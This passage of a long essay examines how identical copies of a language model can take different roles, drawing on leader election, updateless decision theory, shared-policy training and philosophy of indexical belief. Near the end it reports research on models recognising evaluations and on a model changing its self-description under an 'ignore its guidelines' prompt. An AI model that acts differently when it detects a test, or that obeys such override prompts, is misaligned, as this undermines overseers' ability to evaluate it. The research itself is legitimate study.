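If each number consists of k coin flips, the two are equal with probability 1/2ᵏ. If the instances choose at random whenever their numbers match, the pair earns 10 − 5/2ᵏ on average: 5 with no flips exchanged, 7.5 with one, and more than 9.99 with ten. Four copies can divide four jobs among themselves by ranking their numbers. If each copy instead picks a job at random, that is equivalent to drawing from a set of only four numbers, and all four draws differ just 9% of the time. If they draw from a million numbers, the chance that any two match is only about six in a million.

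This works only if the numbers are independent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. Two copies with the same seed draw the same numbers, so they are no better off than with a shared coin.

Messages can't help exactly identical copies take different roles unless each copy has its own source of randomness, because each would receive the same message it had just sent. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called leader election, in which a network of processors must choose exactly one of its members as leader, and each processor must end up knowing whether it is the leader. The network is called anonymous if the processors have no names and run the same program.

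Dana Angluin studied the problem in 1980. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* calls hers the seminal paper in the area and credits her with finding conditions under which election is impossible. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, report her argument for a ring of four processors. Processors on opposite sides are always in the same state, so if one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite decides the same thing at the same moment. The program therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes.

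The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof for a ring of any size in which all processors act in step:

1. At the start, every processor is in the same state.
2. If all are in the same state at the beginning of a round, all send the same messages.
3. So all receive the same messages, do the same calculation on them, and end the round in the same state.
4. By induction, they are in the same state after every round, and no round can single one of them out.

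The proof covers every deterministic program, including one that has information about the ring's size. So in the running example, two instances that began exactly alike and respond deterministically will never diverge, however long they talk to each other.

Real machines don't run in perfect synchrony, and small differences in timing may break the symmetry on most occasions, but they don't guarantee it. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* presents a theorem that no program guaranteed to finish can elect a leader in an anonymous network where messages take varying times to arrive. The processors may be in different states for a while, but some order of events always brings them back into the same state, and a program can't exclude that order. Timing can guarantee a leader only with help from something outside the copies, such as a file that only one instance at a time can claim.

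The shape of the network can also distinguish identical processors. Aspnes contrasts a ring, where all positions are equivalent, with a line whose processors can tell left from right. Each processor on the line can be identified by its distance from the left end, without an assigned name. If the processors can't tell left from right, flipping the line pairs each one with its mirror image, so position no longer identifies them uniquely.

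Itai and Rodeh's remedy for the ring is to give each processor its own random numbers. In their simplest program, the processors know that there are n of them and act in step. All are active at first, and the program goes through rounds:

1. If a processors are active, each of them becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Every candidate sends a signal round the ring, so that after n steps all the processors have counted the candidates.
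3. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader.
4. If there are several, only they stay active for the next round. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With two processors, a round produces exactly one candidate half the time, so they need two rounds on average. Four processors need about 2.24. Itai and Rodeh prove that the average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. Each round takes longer in a larger ring because signals travel further, but the number of rounds hardly increases.

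Two processors choosing at random could keep making the same choice forever, though the chance that they are still undecided after k rounds is only 1/2ᵏ. Not knowing the ring's size is a harder problem. Itai and Rodeh show that no program can then work out the size without some risk of error, so copies that divide work this way should be told how many of them there are.

Once a network has a leader, the leader can give every processor a different label. In a ring, it can take the number 1 and pass 2 to its neighbour, which passes 3 to the next, and so on. Conversely, processors that already have different numbers can elect the one with the largest. Having a leader is therefore roughly equivalent to having distinct labels. A surrounding program that assigns jobs to the copies acts as their leader, so they don't need to elect one.

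### Choosing a whole policy

Giving each copy a label doesn't settle which copy does which job. Suppose instances 1 and 2 know their numbers, but nobody has decided which number goes with which job. Having 1 write the parser and 2 write the tests is as good as the reverse, and each instance has to work out what to do without discussing it with the other.

Wei Dai raised this problem in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In his example, one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives the number 2. Each chooses option A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Dai used the example against his own theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had designed partly for agents that exist in several copies.

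An agent in standard decision theory first updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks the best action for the situation it finds itself in. UDT treats a decision as the output of a program for a given input. The agent asks what would follow, wherever the program runs, if it produced this output or that one. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the original version, now known as UDT1, as a formula. On receiving the input X, the program calculates for each possible output Y

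EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E)

and produces the output for which the result is highest. Here E is one complete history of how the world might go, and U(E) is how good that history is. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the program responded to X with Y. The sum runs over all the possible histories, so EU_X(Y) is the expected utility of answering X with Y. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition", because what a program's output leads to is partly a question about mathematics. He leaves open how it would work.

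In the running example, instance 1 receives X = 1. Let q be the probability, according to M, that the program writes tests on receiving 2. If q doesn't depend on what instance 1 does, writing the parser is worth 10q and writing the tests is worth 10(1 − q). So instance 1 needs a value for q. But the program uses the same kind of calculation to choose what to do on receiving 2, and that calculation depends on what the program does on receiving 1.

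Nothing in UDT1 breaks this circle. If M treats both answers as equally likely, then q = 1/2 and both jobs are worth 5. The program needs some rule for ties, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. Instance 2 faces the same tie and has the same rule, so both write the parser and earn 0. Noticing that the two are copies doesn't help. If instance 1 concludes that instance 2 will make the same choice, both jobs are worth 0, so they tie again and the result is the same.

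Dai had assumed that a program that picked the best output for each input would thereby arrive at the best overall policy. His case shows that it need not. His repair, UDT1.1, makes the program choose the policy directly. Before it looks at its input, it calculates for every policy f that it might have

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The terms change only slightly:

- f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "1 → parser, 2 → tests".
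- E is again a complete history of the world, and the sum again covers every possible history.
- M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the program followed f on every input, in every place where it runs.
- U(E) is again how good that history is.

The program finds the mapping with the highest value, which McAllister writes as f\*. Only then does it use its input, and it outputs f\*(X). In the running example there are four mappings, and each leads to one history with certainty:

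| On receiving 1 | On receiving 2 | EU(f) |
|---|---|---|
| parser | parser | 0 |
| parser | tests | 10 |
| tests | parser | 10 |
| tests | tests | 0 |

The reasoning is no longer circular, because no line of the table requires a guess about the other instance. Two of the mappings are still tied at 10, but the tie is harmless because both instances do the same calculation with the same rule for ties. If the rule is to take the first of the best mappings in the list, both choose "1 → parser, 2 → tests", and each then looks up its own number to find its task. The alphabetical rule that made UDT1 fail helps here, because the copies need to choose the same mapping and differ only in which part of it they carry out.

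If each instance broke the tie with its own private coin flip, the two would pick different mappings half the time, and the pair would be back to earning 5. For example, instance 1 might follow "1 → parser, 2 → tests" while instance 2 followed the reverse, and both would write the parser.

UDT1.1 resembles team reasoning, which left open how members get from the team's best combination of actions to their own parts when the parts differ, and how they choose between two equally good combinations. Each copy can find its part from a label in its input, and copies break ties in the same way because they share code. People can't count on each other to do that. Dai presented the repair as straightforward only for agents that already have the same code and preferences.

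The calculation also becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. With m possible inputs and two actions, there are 2ᵐ policies. An instance that could receive any sequence of ten yes-or-no signals has 1,024 possible inputs, so its number of policies has more than 300 digits. A language model's possible inputs are all the texts that fit into its context, so no instance could compare its policies one by one. A plan written by a person or another instance avoids this search. For example, "Instance 1 writes the parser and instance 2 writes the tests" specifies the relevant part of the policy, and the copies only have to follow it.

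### Whether UDT1 needed the repair

Some readers of Dai's post objected that UDT1 could handle his case without repair, given suitable assumptions. UDT1 doesn't specify M, so suppose M assigns probability 1 to the other copy writing the tests when the input is 1, and to the other copy writing the parser when the input is 2. Instance 1 then expects 10 from writing the parser and 0 from writing the tests, so it writes the parser. Instance 2 writes the tests for a similar reason, and both predictions are correct.

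The obvious reply was that this is cheating, because anyone who already knows the right answer can choose an M that leads to it, and could just as easily choose one that leads to the worst answer. M is supposed to be a general way of estimating consequences, so it shouldn't contain the solution to one particular problem.

The defence of UDT1 then became more interesting. It imposed three conditions on M that make no mention of which answer is right:

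- M is certain about what would follow from each output.
- The program gets the utility it expects from the output it actually produces.
- If someone interfered with one copy and made it produce the other output instead, M would also have been right about the result.

In Dai's case, every M that satisfies these conditions makes the copies choose differently. The agent's designer could pick any such M, perhaps with a tie-breaking rule, and the agent would succeed.

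But the conditions do not guarantee the best outcome. Together they require only that each copy correctly predicts the other and responds as well as it can. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In Dai's case every deterministic equilibrium succeeds. Suppose instead that the pair earns 10 if instance 1 writes the parser and instance 2 the tests, 8 if they swap roles, and still 0 if they match. An M that assigns probability 1 to the swapped roles satisfies all three conditions. Switching alone would reduce the payoff to 0, so neither instance switches and they earn 8. UDT1.1 compares the payoffs of the two mappings and picks the one that earns 10.

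It is also doubtful that either copy should be certain what the other will do. When two assignments are equally good, an honest estimate should presumably be uncertain, which brings back the problem of the tie. The person who proposed the three conditions was not optimistic that they would be enough in other games.

A later exchange about what UDT1.1 adds focused on a game with two buttons. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is clearly right, but one participant argued that UDT1 can't recommend it.

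His version of UDT1 works with proofs instead of probabilities. When told to press button 1, the program tries to prove a statement of the form "if every instance that receives this instruction presses button 1, the utility will be 500". It can't, because the utility also depends on what the program does when it receives the other instruction. UDT1.1 looks for proofs about whole mappings from instructions to actions. It can prove that the mapping "press whichever button you are told to press" yields 500, so it adopts that mapping.

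Another participant saw no difficulty, since obeying seemed better unless one expected the other player to do the opposite. Using probabilities makes the case for obeying stronger. A player who obeys wins at least $100 whatever the other does, and a player who disobeys wins at most $100. Obeying is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better unless one is sure that the other player will do the opposite of whatever one does. A version of UDT1 that uses probabilities can handle this case.

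So the two-button game shows a weakness in reasoning by proof alone more than in choosing one output at a time. Dai's case is the better test for identical copies, because what each should do depends on what the other will do. The participant who proposed the two-button game pointed out that UDT1.1 isn't needed when the copies have the same input and only have to match, as in Hi-Lo. A UDT1 agent can reason that the other copy will do whatever it does, so both choose High.

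### Training copies to divide the work

A language model gets its policy from training rather than by calculating it with UDT1.1. Training usually changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises the reward. Whether such steps can lead identical copies to different jobs is a separate question.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share a payoff and follow the same policy. In its main example, two self-driving taxis can each serve a group of people who want to go home or a group who want to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. Identical taxis that must use the same policy do best by each tossing a fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average. If one taxi has a permit only for the home trip and the other only for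 the work trip, improving the policy in small steps leads directly to the right division, because the permits already distinguish the taxis.

The paper's first theorem concerns locally optimal policies, which no small change made by all the members together would improve. In any game where the members share a payoff, such a policy is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single member could do better by changing its behaviour, even drastically.

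The running example shows why. Suppose instance 1 writes the parser with probability p and instance 2 with probability q. The pair earns on average

V = 10[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

If only instance 1 changes its probability, V changes at the rate 10(1 − 2q). If both must use the same p, V is 20p(1 − p) and changes at the rate 20(1 − 2p), which is twice as fast when q = p. So whenever one instance could gain by shifting slightly towards the parser, both would gain by making that shift together. At p = 1/2, neither kind of change gains anything. The general proof uses the same idea. When all the members shift their probabilities by a tiny amount, it is far more likely that one member acts differently as a result than that several do, so a shift that would help if one member made it alone also helps the team when all of them make it.

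Suppose a developer has trained two copies with one shared policy until they reach the fair coin. The theorem implies that training only one copy further cannot improve the result, because as long as the other copy tosses a fair coin, the average payoff stays at 5. To raise it, the developer has to change at least two copies at once.

Changing both instances' probabilities at once raises V if they change in opposite directions. Let instance 1 write the parser with probability 1/2 + e and instance 2 with probability 1/2 − e. Then V = 5 + 20e², which grows from 5 to 10 as e goes from 0 to 1/2. The fair coin therefore gives the highest V when both instances must use the same probability, but the lowest when their probabilities move equally in opposite directions. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy remains locally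 optimal when the members may change separately if and only if it involves no chance.

They count this as instability because if one copy drifts slightly away from the fair coin, the other comes to prefer one of the jobs. To find out how common such cases are, they generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and looked for the best shared policy in each. When payoffs were drawn at random, the best policy relied on chance in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. It never did in games built to reward everyone for doing the same thing. For copies that have to do different jobs, this kind of instability can be useful as well as dangerous, since moving away from the fair coin leads to the division of labour they need.

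Sometimes a team without labels shouldn't try to divide the work. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots each choose action a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Under a shared policy, the chance of getting one b and nine c's is at most about 39%, which the robots reach if each picks b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. That outcome would have to be worth more than two and a half times as much as all choosing a to justify the attempt, so the best shared policy is for everyone to choose a. With labels, one robot could be assigned b and the rest c, and the team would earn the higher reward every time.

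Labels fit easily into training with shared weights. Emmons and colleagues note that agents with one policy needn't behave identically, because the policy can respond to the different states they are in. They use John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" to describe choosing such a policy before anyone knows which agent will be in which state. At that stage, even agents with different abilities are in symmetrical positions if each is equally likely to get any of the roles. Developers who train many agents together often have them share one network, and Emmons and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this sharing was crucial to learning the best way to communicate.

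A developer who wants such agents to specialise can add each one's number to its input. In the running example, the network then learns two probabilities: p₁, of writing the parser after reading the number 1, and p₂, of writing it after reading the number 2. The average payoff is

V = 10[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

This is the formula for two separately trained instances, except that p₁ and p₂ now belong to a single policy, so they can move in opposite directions without two sets of weights. If both probabilities start at exactly 1/2, training doesn't push them either way, but a network's random initial weights make that exact balance very unlikely. If p₁ starts slightly above 1/2 and p₂ slightly below, each small training step raises p₁ and lowers p₂, until the policy reliably chooses the parser when given the number 1 and the tests when given the number 2.

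If the small initial difference had gone the other way, training would have produced the opposite assignment, which is just as good. UDT1.1 needed a rule to break the tie, but here an accident breaks it once for all the copies, because they share the weights that record the result. The developer can then start as many new instances as needed and give any of them either number. However, if two instances on the same job receive the number 1 by mistake, both will reliably write the parser, because training has taught them to do so when given that number.

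## Whether reading one's role is a first-person belief

The simplest role label is a line like "You are instance 2" in one instance's context. All sides can accept that this works, but they disagree about the state it produces in that instance. On the first-person view, the state is the belief "I am instance 2". Sceptics can describe it as a link between a name in the plan and what the instance does, and those who count the pair as one agent can describe it as part of that agent's internal organization.

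### Four ways to divide the work

A developer could set up the work on the parser and the tests in any of four ways:

- No label: both instances receive the full plan, and nothing marks which instance is reading it.
- Label: both receive the full plan, and each also receives "You are instance 1" or "You are instance 2".
- Task only: one instance receives "Write the parser" and the other "Write the tests". Neither sees the plan.
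- Permissions: both receive the full plan without a label, but one can change only the parser file and the other only the test file.

| Design | Do both jobs get done? | First-person view | Impersonal view | One agent or "we" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | At best half the time | Each believes the plan, but neither believes "I am instance 2" | Each believes the plan, but nothing connects it to what one of them does | "We" are to do both jobs, but nothing directs either instance |
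| Label | Yes | Instance 2 believes "I am instance 2" | Instance 2 believes the plan, and the label connects the name "instance 2" to its actions | The pair believes the plan, and the label directs one part of the pair |
| Task only | Yes | Instance 2 believes "I am to write the tests" | Instance 2 wants the program to have tests and needs no belief about itself | Instance 2 works like a hand |
| Permissions | Yes, if a failed attempt costs little time | Neither has to believe "I am instance 2" before it tries | Both believe the plan, and they differ in what they can do | The pair believes the plan, and its parts differ in what they can do |

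Without a label, the instances are in the same position as Lewis's two gods, and they can do better than chance only by making their own labels.

In the task-only design, the views differ over what the instance intends. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, counts an intention to donate to Oxfam as first-person, and apparently as the same intention as "that I donate to Oxfam". On this view, if the message "Write the tests" gives instance 2 an intention to write the tests, that intention is first-person even though the instance doesn't know its number. But the message might produce only the goal that the program have tests, which isn't about instance 2. The instance could type the same text in either case.

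The permissions design can turn into the labelled one. If an instance tries to edit the parser file and the system refuses, the error message is an input that the other instance doesn't get. If the refused instance remembers the plan, it could conclude "so I am not instance 1", or it could try the other file without drawing any conclusion about itself.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose two processes, A and B, run in the labelled design. A has the label "You are instance 1" and writes the parser, while B has the label "You are instance 2" and writes the tests. The developer then starts again with the labels swapped, and A writes the tests.

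Every view predicts this. On the first-person view, A now believes "I am instance 2". On the impersonal view, the name "instance 2" now connects to A's actions, and on the single-agent view, the developer has rewired the agent. So the swap shows that the label affects what A does, but not what kind of state the label produces. Both jobs also get done even if the label is wrong. If a register elsewhere still lists A as instance 1, for example, A may now have a false belief about which instance it is, but this doesn't affect the work.

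Changing the plan while keeping the labels is a little more informative. A network trained to write tests whenever it reads the number 2 would keep writing them even if a new plan assigned that job to instance 1. An instance that follows the new plan must be combining its label with what the plan assigns. This rules out a fixed link between the label and one job, but not the sceptics' account, because an impersonal belief or an active name can also combine with a plan.

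### Criteria that don't mention action

If whatever state makes instance 2 write the tests counted as a first-person belief, the essential indexical thesis would be true by definition, as Cappelen and Dever warned. Defenders of the first-person view therefore need a way to recognise first-person thoughts without appealing to action.

Under one criterion, given in Salje's *The Essential Non-Indexical* (2019), a concept is first-person if every use of it refers to whoever is using it. By this test, the active self-name that Millikan describes is not first-person. Each human has a different one, and it refers to her, but not because she is the one using it.

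That alternative is harder to defend for copies of a model. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, treats "now" as an indexical because it refers to a different moment each time, and a similar argument applies to instances. They have the same weights, so all of them can use any representation the weights make possible. If one such representation is about whichever instance uses it and leads that instance to act, then it refers to different instances in different contexts and is also an indexical.

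A sceptic could reply that the label makes "instance 2" an active name in only one context. But the shared weights would need a general way to turn "You are instance N" into an active name for N, and a state that does this for any N is at least very close to the belief "I am N". A better reply may be that the state affects what the instance does without referring to it.

The other criterion is immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who judges that he is bored because he feels bored can't be right that somebody is bored and wrong only about who it is. This immunity depends on the evidence for the judgement. If a therapist tells a client that he is bored, but is reading from another client's file, the client may be right that somebody is bored but wrong that it is him. Salje concludes that a judgement about oneself is never immune when it rests on what someone else has said.

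So instance 2's belief "I am instance 2" is not immune. It rests on an identification that could be mistaken, because the program that sends out the labels might have sent this one to the wrong process. Some of the instance's other beliefs may be immune. An instance reads only its own context, so if it notices that the context contains a plan, it can hardly be right about the plan and wrong about whose context it is. But "I wrote the parser" is not immune, since a program could have pasted in another instance's work. If models have beliefs at all, this criterion distinguishes among them regardless of which ones lead to action.

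### Why "I" is not enough either

Most of the debate is about what "I" adds to impersonal knowledge. Salje asks instead what impersonal ways of thinking about oneself add to "I", and answers by imagining a third god who is omniscient apart from one limitation. This god can think of herself as "I", but she can't think "I = δ" for any concept δ that isn't first-person.

She can still know that she is bored, because that takes no identification. Many other beliefs about herself are out of reach:

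1. Some judgements about oneself, such as "I am prime minister", can never rest on introspection or bodily feeling alone.
2. Someone is prime minister only because she has certain publicly recognisable properties and her society has a rule that whoever has them holds the office.
3. To know that she holds it, she must therefore know about these properties in the way that others do, and identify herself as the person who has them.
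4. The third god can't make that identification, so she can't have a justified belief about any social role of her own.

People need a mirror or another person to learn their eye colour, but a creature with a different body might sense it from the inside. Being prime minister is different, because no change of body would let anyone sense it.

The god could still form the belief on a hunch and act on it once. But Salje thinks unjustified beliefs don't last, so they can't support consistent action over time, such as a career. A belief can support such action without being true. Someone whose parents told her the wrong date for her birthday will celebrate it on the wrong day every year.

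"Instance 2" is also a role assigned from outside the instance. In the unlabelled design, an instance might be able to think of itself as "I" and know the whole plan, yet have no grounds for believing "I = instance 2". Unlike the god, it could think this if somebody told it, and the label provides that information. The belief requires both "I" and "instance 2", because "I" alone doesn't identify a particular job and "instance 2" alone doesn't identify whose job it is.

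The task-only design seems to avoid this, since instance 2 writes the tests without knowing its number. But suppose the message "Instance 2 should stop and save its work" later appears in a channel that both instances read. The labelled instance can tell that the message is for it, but the task-only instance can't. This fits Salje's claim that identifying oneself matters more for patterns of action than for single acts, which Salje presents as a complement to the essential indexical thesis.

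### Plans with timed steps

Morgan thinks the sceptics are right about "I" but wrong about "now". For any intentional action, one can ask why this agent is doing it when others are not, and why the agent is doing it at this time and not at another. Morgan holds that these questions must have answers, though the answers may be shallow.

In an example from Magidor, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her intention isn't about herself, but it explains why she is the one who donates, because a person's intentions can lead only to that person's actions. Morgan considers someone who takes remote control of another person's unconscious body. Even then, the action belongs to the person who has the intention.

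Time works differently, because an intention formed at nine can lead to an action at eleven. The time at which someone has an intention therefore doesn't explain when she acts. Suppose Morgan does a physiotherapy exercise at 12:03. An intention to do it at some time or other doesn't explain why he does it then, and an intention to do it at 12:03 explains this only if he also believes that it is 12:03 *now*.

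One objection is that people can choose who acts by delegating. Ofra could ask Herman to make the donation, so perhaps she needs an "I" thought to select herself instead. Morgan answers that asking Herman would itself be Ofra's action, and Herman would then act on his own intention. Ofra therefore never has to select herself as the source of her own action.

This explains the task-only design well. If only instance 2 has the goal that the program have tests, that is enough to explain why it, rather than another instance, writes them. But a shared plan that assigns jobs by name has to mention the agent. Morgan recognises that if Ofra's intention had been that *Ofra* donate, one could ask why it led her to donate unless she knew that she was Ofra.

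The contrast between "I" and "now" may also disappear if the copies are one agent. Morgan bases the contrast on the fact that an agent exists at many times but not "over" many agents. But a single agent with two instances has to act through one or the other, much as it has to act at one time or another. Morgan could reply that this is only a choice of means, like using one shoulder muscle and not another, and that it can happen without any thought, but then the single-agent view would also rely on wiring.

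Suppose the plan now has instance 2 start the tests at 12:03, when the parser should be ready. Instance 2 has its label but no clock. It believes "I am to start at 12:03" but has no reason to start at any particular moment until an input tells it the time. Both instances can receive the same input, because "It is 12:03" is true for everyone who reads it at that moment, unlike "You are instance 2", which is true for only one reader. But the message goes out of date, so if someone saves it in the common notes, it will mislead an instance that reads it at one o'clock.

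The developer could also leave the timing to a scheduler, a program that starts instance 2 at 12:03 with the message "Write the tests". The scheduler would follow the timed part of the plan, and the instance would form an intention and act on it immediately. Morgan accepts that if intentions lasted only for the moment of action, they could explain the action's timing without "now". Such an instance may therefore be a counterexample to the claim that every action needs a "now" thought. Morgan could answer that such brief states are not intentions, since on many accounts the purpose of intentions is to coordinate action over time.

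### Why a designer would build in an "I"

Ismael and Pollock (2006), in *So You Think You Exist?*, consider why someone building a robot would need to give it an "I". A chess-playing robot has to distinguish the present position on the board from possible later ones, but it doesn't need to think about particular times or about itself. An instance with the instruction "once the parser exists, write the tests" is in a similar situation.

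A robot needs an "I" when it has goals about itself and has to learn what it can do. Its builders could instead state its goals using a description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". This works if the description is certain to pick out the robot wherever it operates, but no such description is available in advance for a robot that has to cope with unpredictable surroundings. Ismael and Pollock therefore give the robot a symbol that picks it out without describing it, like the moving pointer on a satellite navigation map.

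Copies of a model need such a symbol even in predictable surroundings, because no description in the shared weights could pick out just one of them. A label in the context can pick out one copy, but labels change. Suppose instance 2 crashes, and the developer starts instance 5 with the message "You are taking over from instance 2". If the new instance can think "I now have instance 2's job", this one belief lets it apply everything in the plan about instance 2 to itself. Without some such connection, the developer would have to rewrite the plan.

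Ismael and Pollock also describe a robot with no single location. It sees a room through cameras in the corners of the ceiling and acts through hands on small carts. It can find out which hands are its own by moving and seeing which ones match the movement it senses. Instances without labels could do something similar. If a shared log adds the author's number to every entry, each instance can write a random string, find that string in the log, and read off its own number. The strings must come from separate sources of randomness, or both instances will find two matching entries.

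This account partly answers the objection that "first-person belief" means only "whatever is enough for action". It gives "I" a more specific function, connecting what an agent perceives, wants, remembers and can do. A state could cause an instance to write tests without connecting any of these. But by the same standard, simple agents with narrow tasks can act without an "I", so the account doesn't support the claim that every action needs one.

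Ismael and Pollock also think the symbol could do its job without referring to anything. The robot would conclude "I exist", and it might be wrong. Salje's criterion, by contrast, requires every use of a first-person concept to refer to its user. An instance could therefore have an "I" that works as Ismael and Pollock describe but doesn't meet Salje's criterion.

### What "you" and "I" refer to in a model's text

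A label such as "You are instance 2" works only if "you" refers to the instance reading it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* discusses several things that a model's "I" might refer to. It notes that one running process may serve many users at once, so "I" could refer to all the instances it is running or only to the one in the current conversation. If "you" refers to all of them, the label is false for some of them, or makes no sense. So the label has to convey both a number and that "you" means a single instance.

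In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigates when a model's "I" starts to refer to an AI. The study gave the same forty items to two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, at many points in their training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and later training on example dialogues turns it into an assistant.

When a Pythia base model continued questions such as "Are you conscious?", the "you" never referred to an AI. The model usually wrote the words of a human speaker, such as a person answering a reporter. Only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person statement by an AI, and Šekrst judged all of these to be accidental. The OLMo base model produced 765 such statements, but 74% of them came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot.

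Later training changed this. At the end of basic training, OLMo produced about 6 continuations with an AI speaking as "I" for every 100 that mentioned an AI in the third person. The finished assistant produced 195. But the assistant's descriptions of itself varied with the prompt. It wrote that it was not conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but that it was conscious in 19 of 25 answers when the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines. When prompted to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times out of 25.

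The format of the conversation had an even larger effect. Chat models receive their input with markers that show whose turn it is. Removing these markers reduced the share of continuations in which the assistant wrote about itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. A label such as "You are instance 2" probably depends on the same markers, because they show that "you" in a message to the assistant refers to whoever writes the next turn. Without them, the label might be the first line of a story.

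An assistant's "I" might still refer to the system that produces it, even if the assistant describes itself badly, and Šekrst doesn't conclude otherwise. The models were also tiny by current standards, with between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, so larger models with more training as assistants may be more stable. The study didn't test whether a model uses its label consistently, which matters more for dividing work than whether it gives a consistent account of its consciousness.

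### Whether models can tell which instance they are

Researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the Situational Awareness Dataset, a well-known set of tests from 2024, as asking models to report facts about themselves, recognise text they have written, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to answer in German if the model is an AI and in English if it is not, which models with situational awareness answer in German.

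This test has the same structure as the labelled design without its label, because the model reads two instructions and has to work out which one is for it. But every copy is an AI, so all of them should answer in German, and a copy can pass without distinguishing itself from the others.

Other tests have the same limitation. *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the term "contextual self-localization" for working out whether one is in training, evaluation or deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a study by Needham and colleagues in which models' judgements of whether a scenario was real agreed closely with human judgements. Evaluations were recognizable from features such as a tool for submitting answers. Two instances working on one task are normally both in an evaluation or both in deployment, so knowing which they are in doesn't help them divide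 the task.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise its own earlier output without any memory of producing it. A copy with the same weights would produce output in the same style, so an instance that recognised the style still couldn't tell its own work from another copy's. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* adds questions about a model's own possible answers, such as whether it would refuse a request, and the right answers will usually be the same for every copy.

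Even for these easier questions, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence "conflicted". Models that recognise a test may only have memorised it, and those that describe their own behaviour may be repeating a learned form of answer. The review gives particular weight to a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed the situational awareness tasks, although that result covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

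A test for copies would have to use a fact that is true of only one of them. Researchers could give two instances the same plan but different labels, and ask each to do its job, sign its work, pick out the messages meant for it, and correct a log that lists it under the wrong number. If the label affected only the choice of job, a narrow link between the label and the plan would explain the result. Using the label consistently across all four tasks would suggest that the instance has something like the connecting "I" that Ismael and Pollock describe.

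Looking inside the model would give stronger evidence. Šekrst cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and checked whether the models' reports about themselves changed to match. In Claude Opus models this happened about 20% of the time under favourable conditions. Researchers could similarly replace an instance's internal representation of "instance 2" with that of "instance 1", leaving the text in its context unchanged. If its job, its signature and its choice of messages all changed together, a single internal state would be guiding all three.

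## Whether copies of a model share their goals

In the puzzle, instances 1 and 2 have the same goals as well as the same beliefs. So far the goal has always been a working program, so a role label was enough to divide the work. But copies can have goals that are the same in one sense and opposed in another, and a role label helps them much less in that case.

### Goals that contain "my"

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses the example of two nationalists to show that identical agents can have different preferences. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence, not to the company.) The nationalists live in different countries, and both hold "my country, right or wrong". If the countries go to war, the two will fight on opposite sides and give the same reason. The difference between their goals would be obvious if each man replaced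 "my country" with the country's name.

An indexical goal contains "I" or "my", so it concerns a different thing in each copy that has it. Centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a position marked inside them, give an exact way to distinguish indexical goals from impersonal ones. Let V(w, i) be the value that copy i's goal gives to world w. If both copies have an impersonal goal such as "the program works", V(w, 1) = V(w, 2) for every w. If both have the goal "I get the credit for the program", a world in which copy 1 gets all the credit has a high value for copy 1 and a low one for copy 2.

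Goals can also differ in wording and favour the same outcome:

| Instance 1's goal | Instance 2's goal | Same wording? | Same outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program works | The program works | yes | yes |
| I get the credit | I get the credit | yes | no |
| I get the credit | Instance 1 gets the credit | no | yes |
| The program is in Java | The program is in Python | no | no |

The claim that the copies have the same goals is therefore ambiguous. On Lewis's account, the two instances in the second row desire the same thing because each wants the property of getting the credit, but they can't both get all the credit.

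### One bet and several kinds of goal

Armstrong describes four idealised agents:

- The *non-indexical* agent serves a single cause, such as making paperclips or increasing shareholder value. Its own life and pleasure come second.
- The *total altruist* adds up everyone's wellbeing, including its own.
- The *average altruist* also counts everyone equally but takes the average.
- The *selfish* agent cares about no other copy of itself.

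The first three agree with their copies about which outcomes are better. Selfish copies all want "everything to me!", and so they disagree.

Armstrong uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to work out how these goals affect choices. In one version, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one copy of an agent. If it lands tails, the machine creates two, in separate but identical rooms. Each copy can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. No copy knows how the coin landed or whether another copy exists, and since the copies are identical, they all make the same choice.

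Suppose the copies serve a common cause. After tails, two of them buy the coupon, and the cause gains 2(1 − x). After heads, one buys it, and the cause loses x. The average gain is

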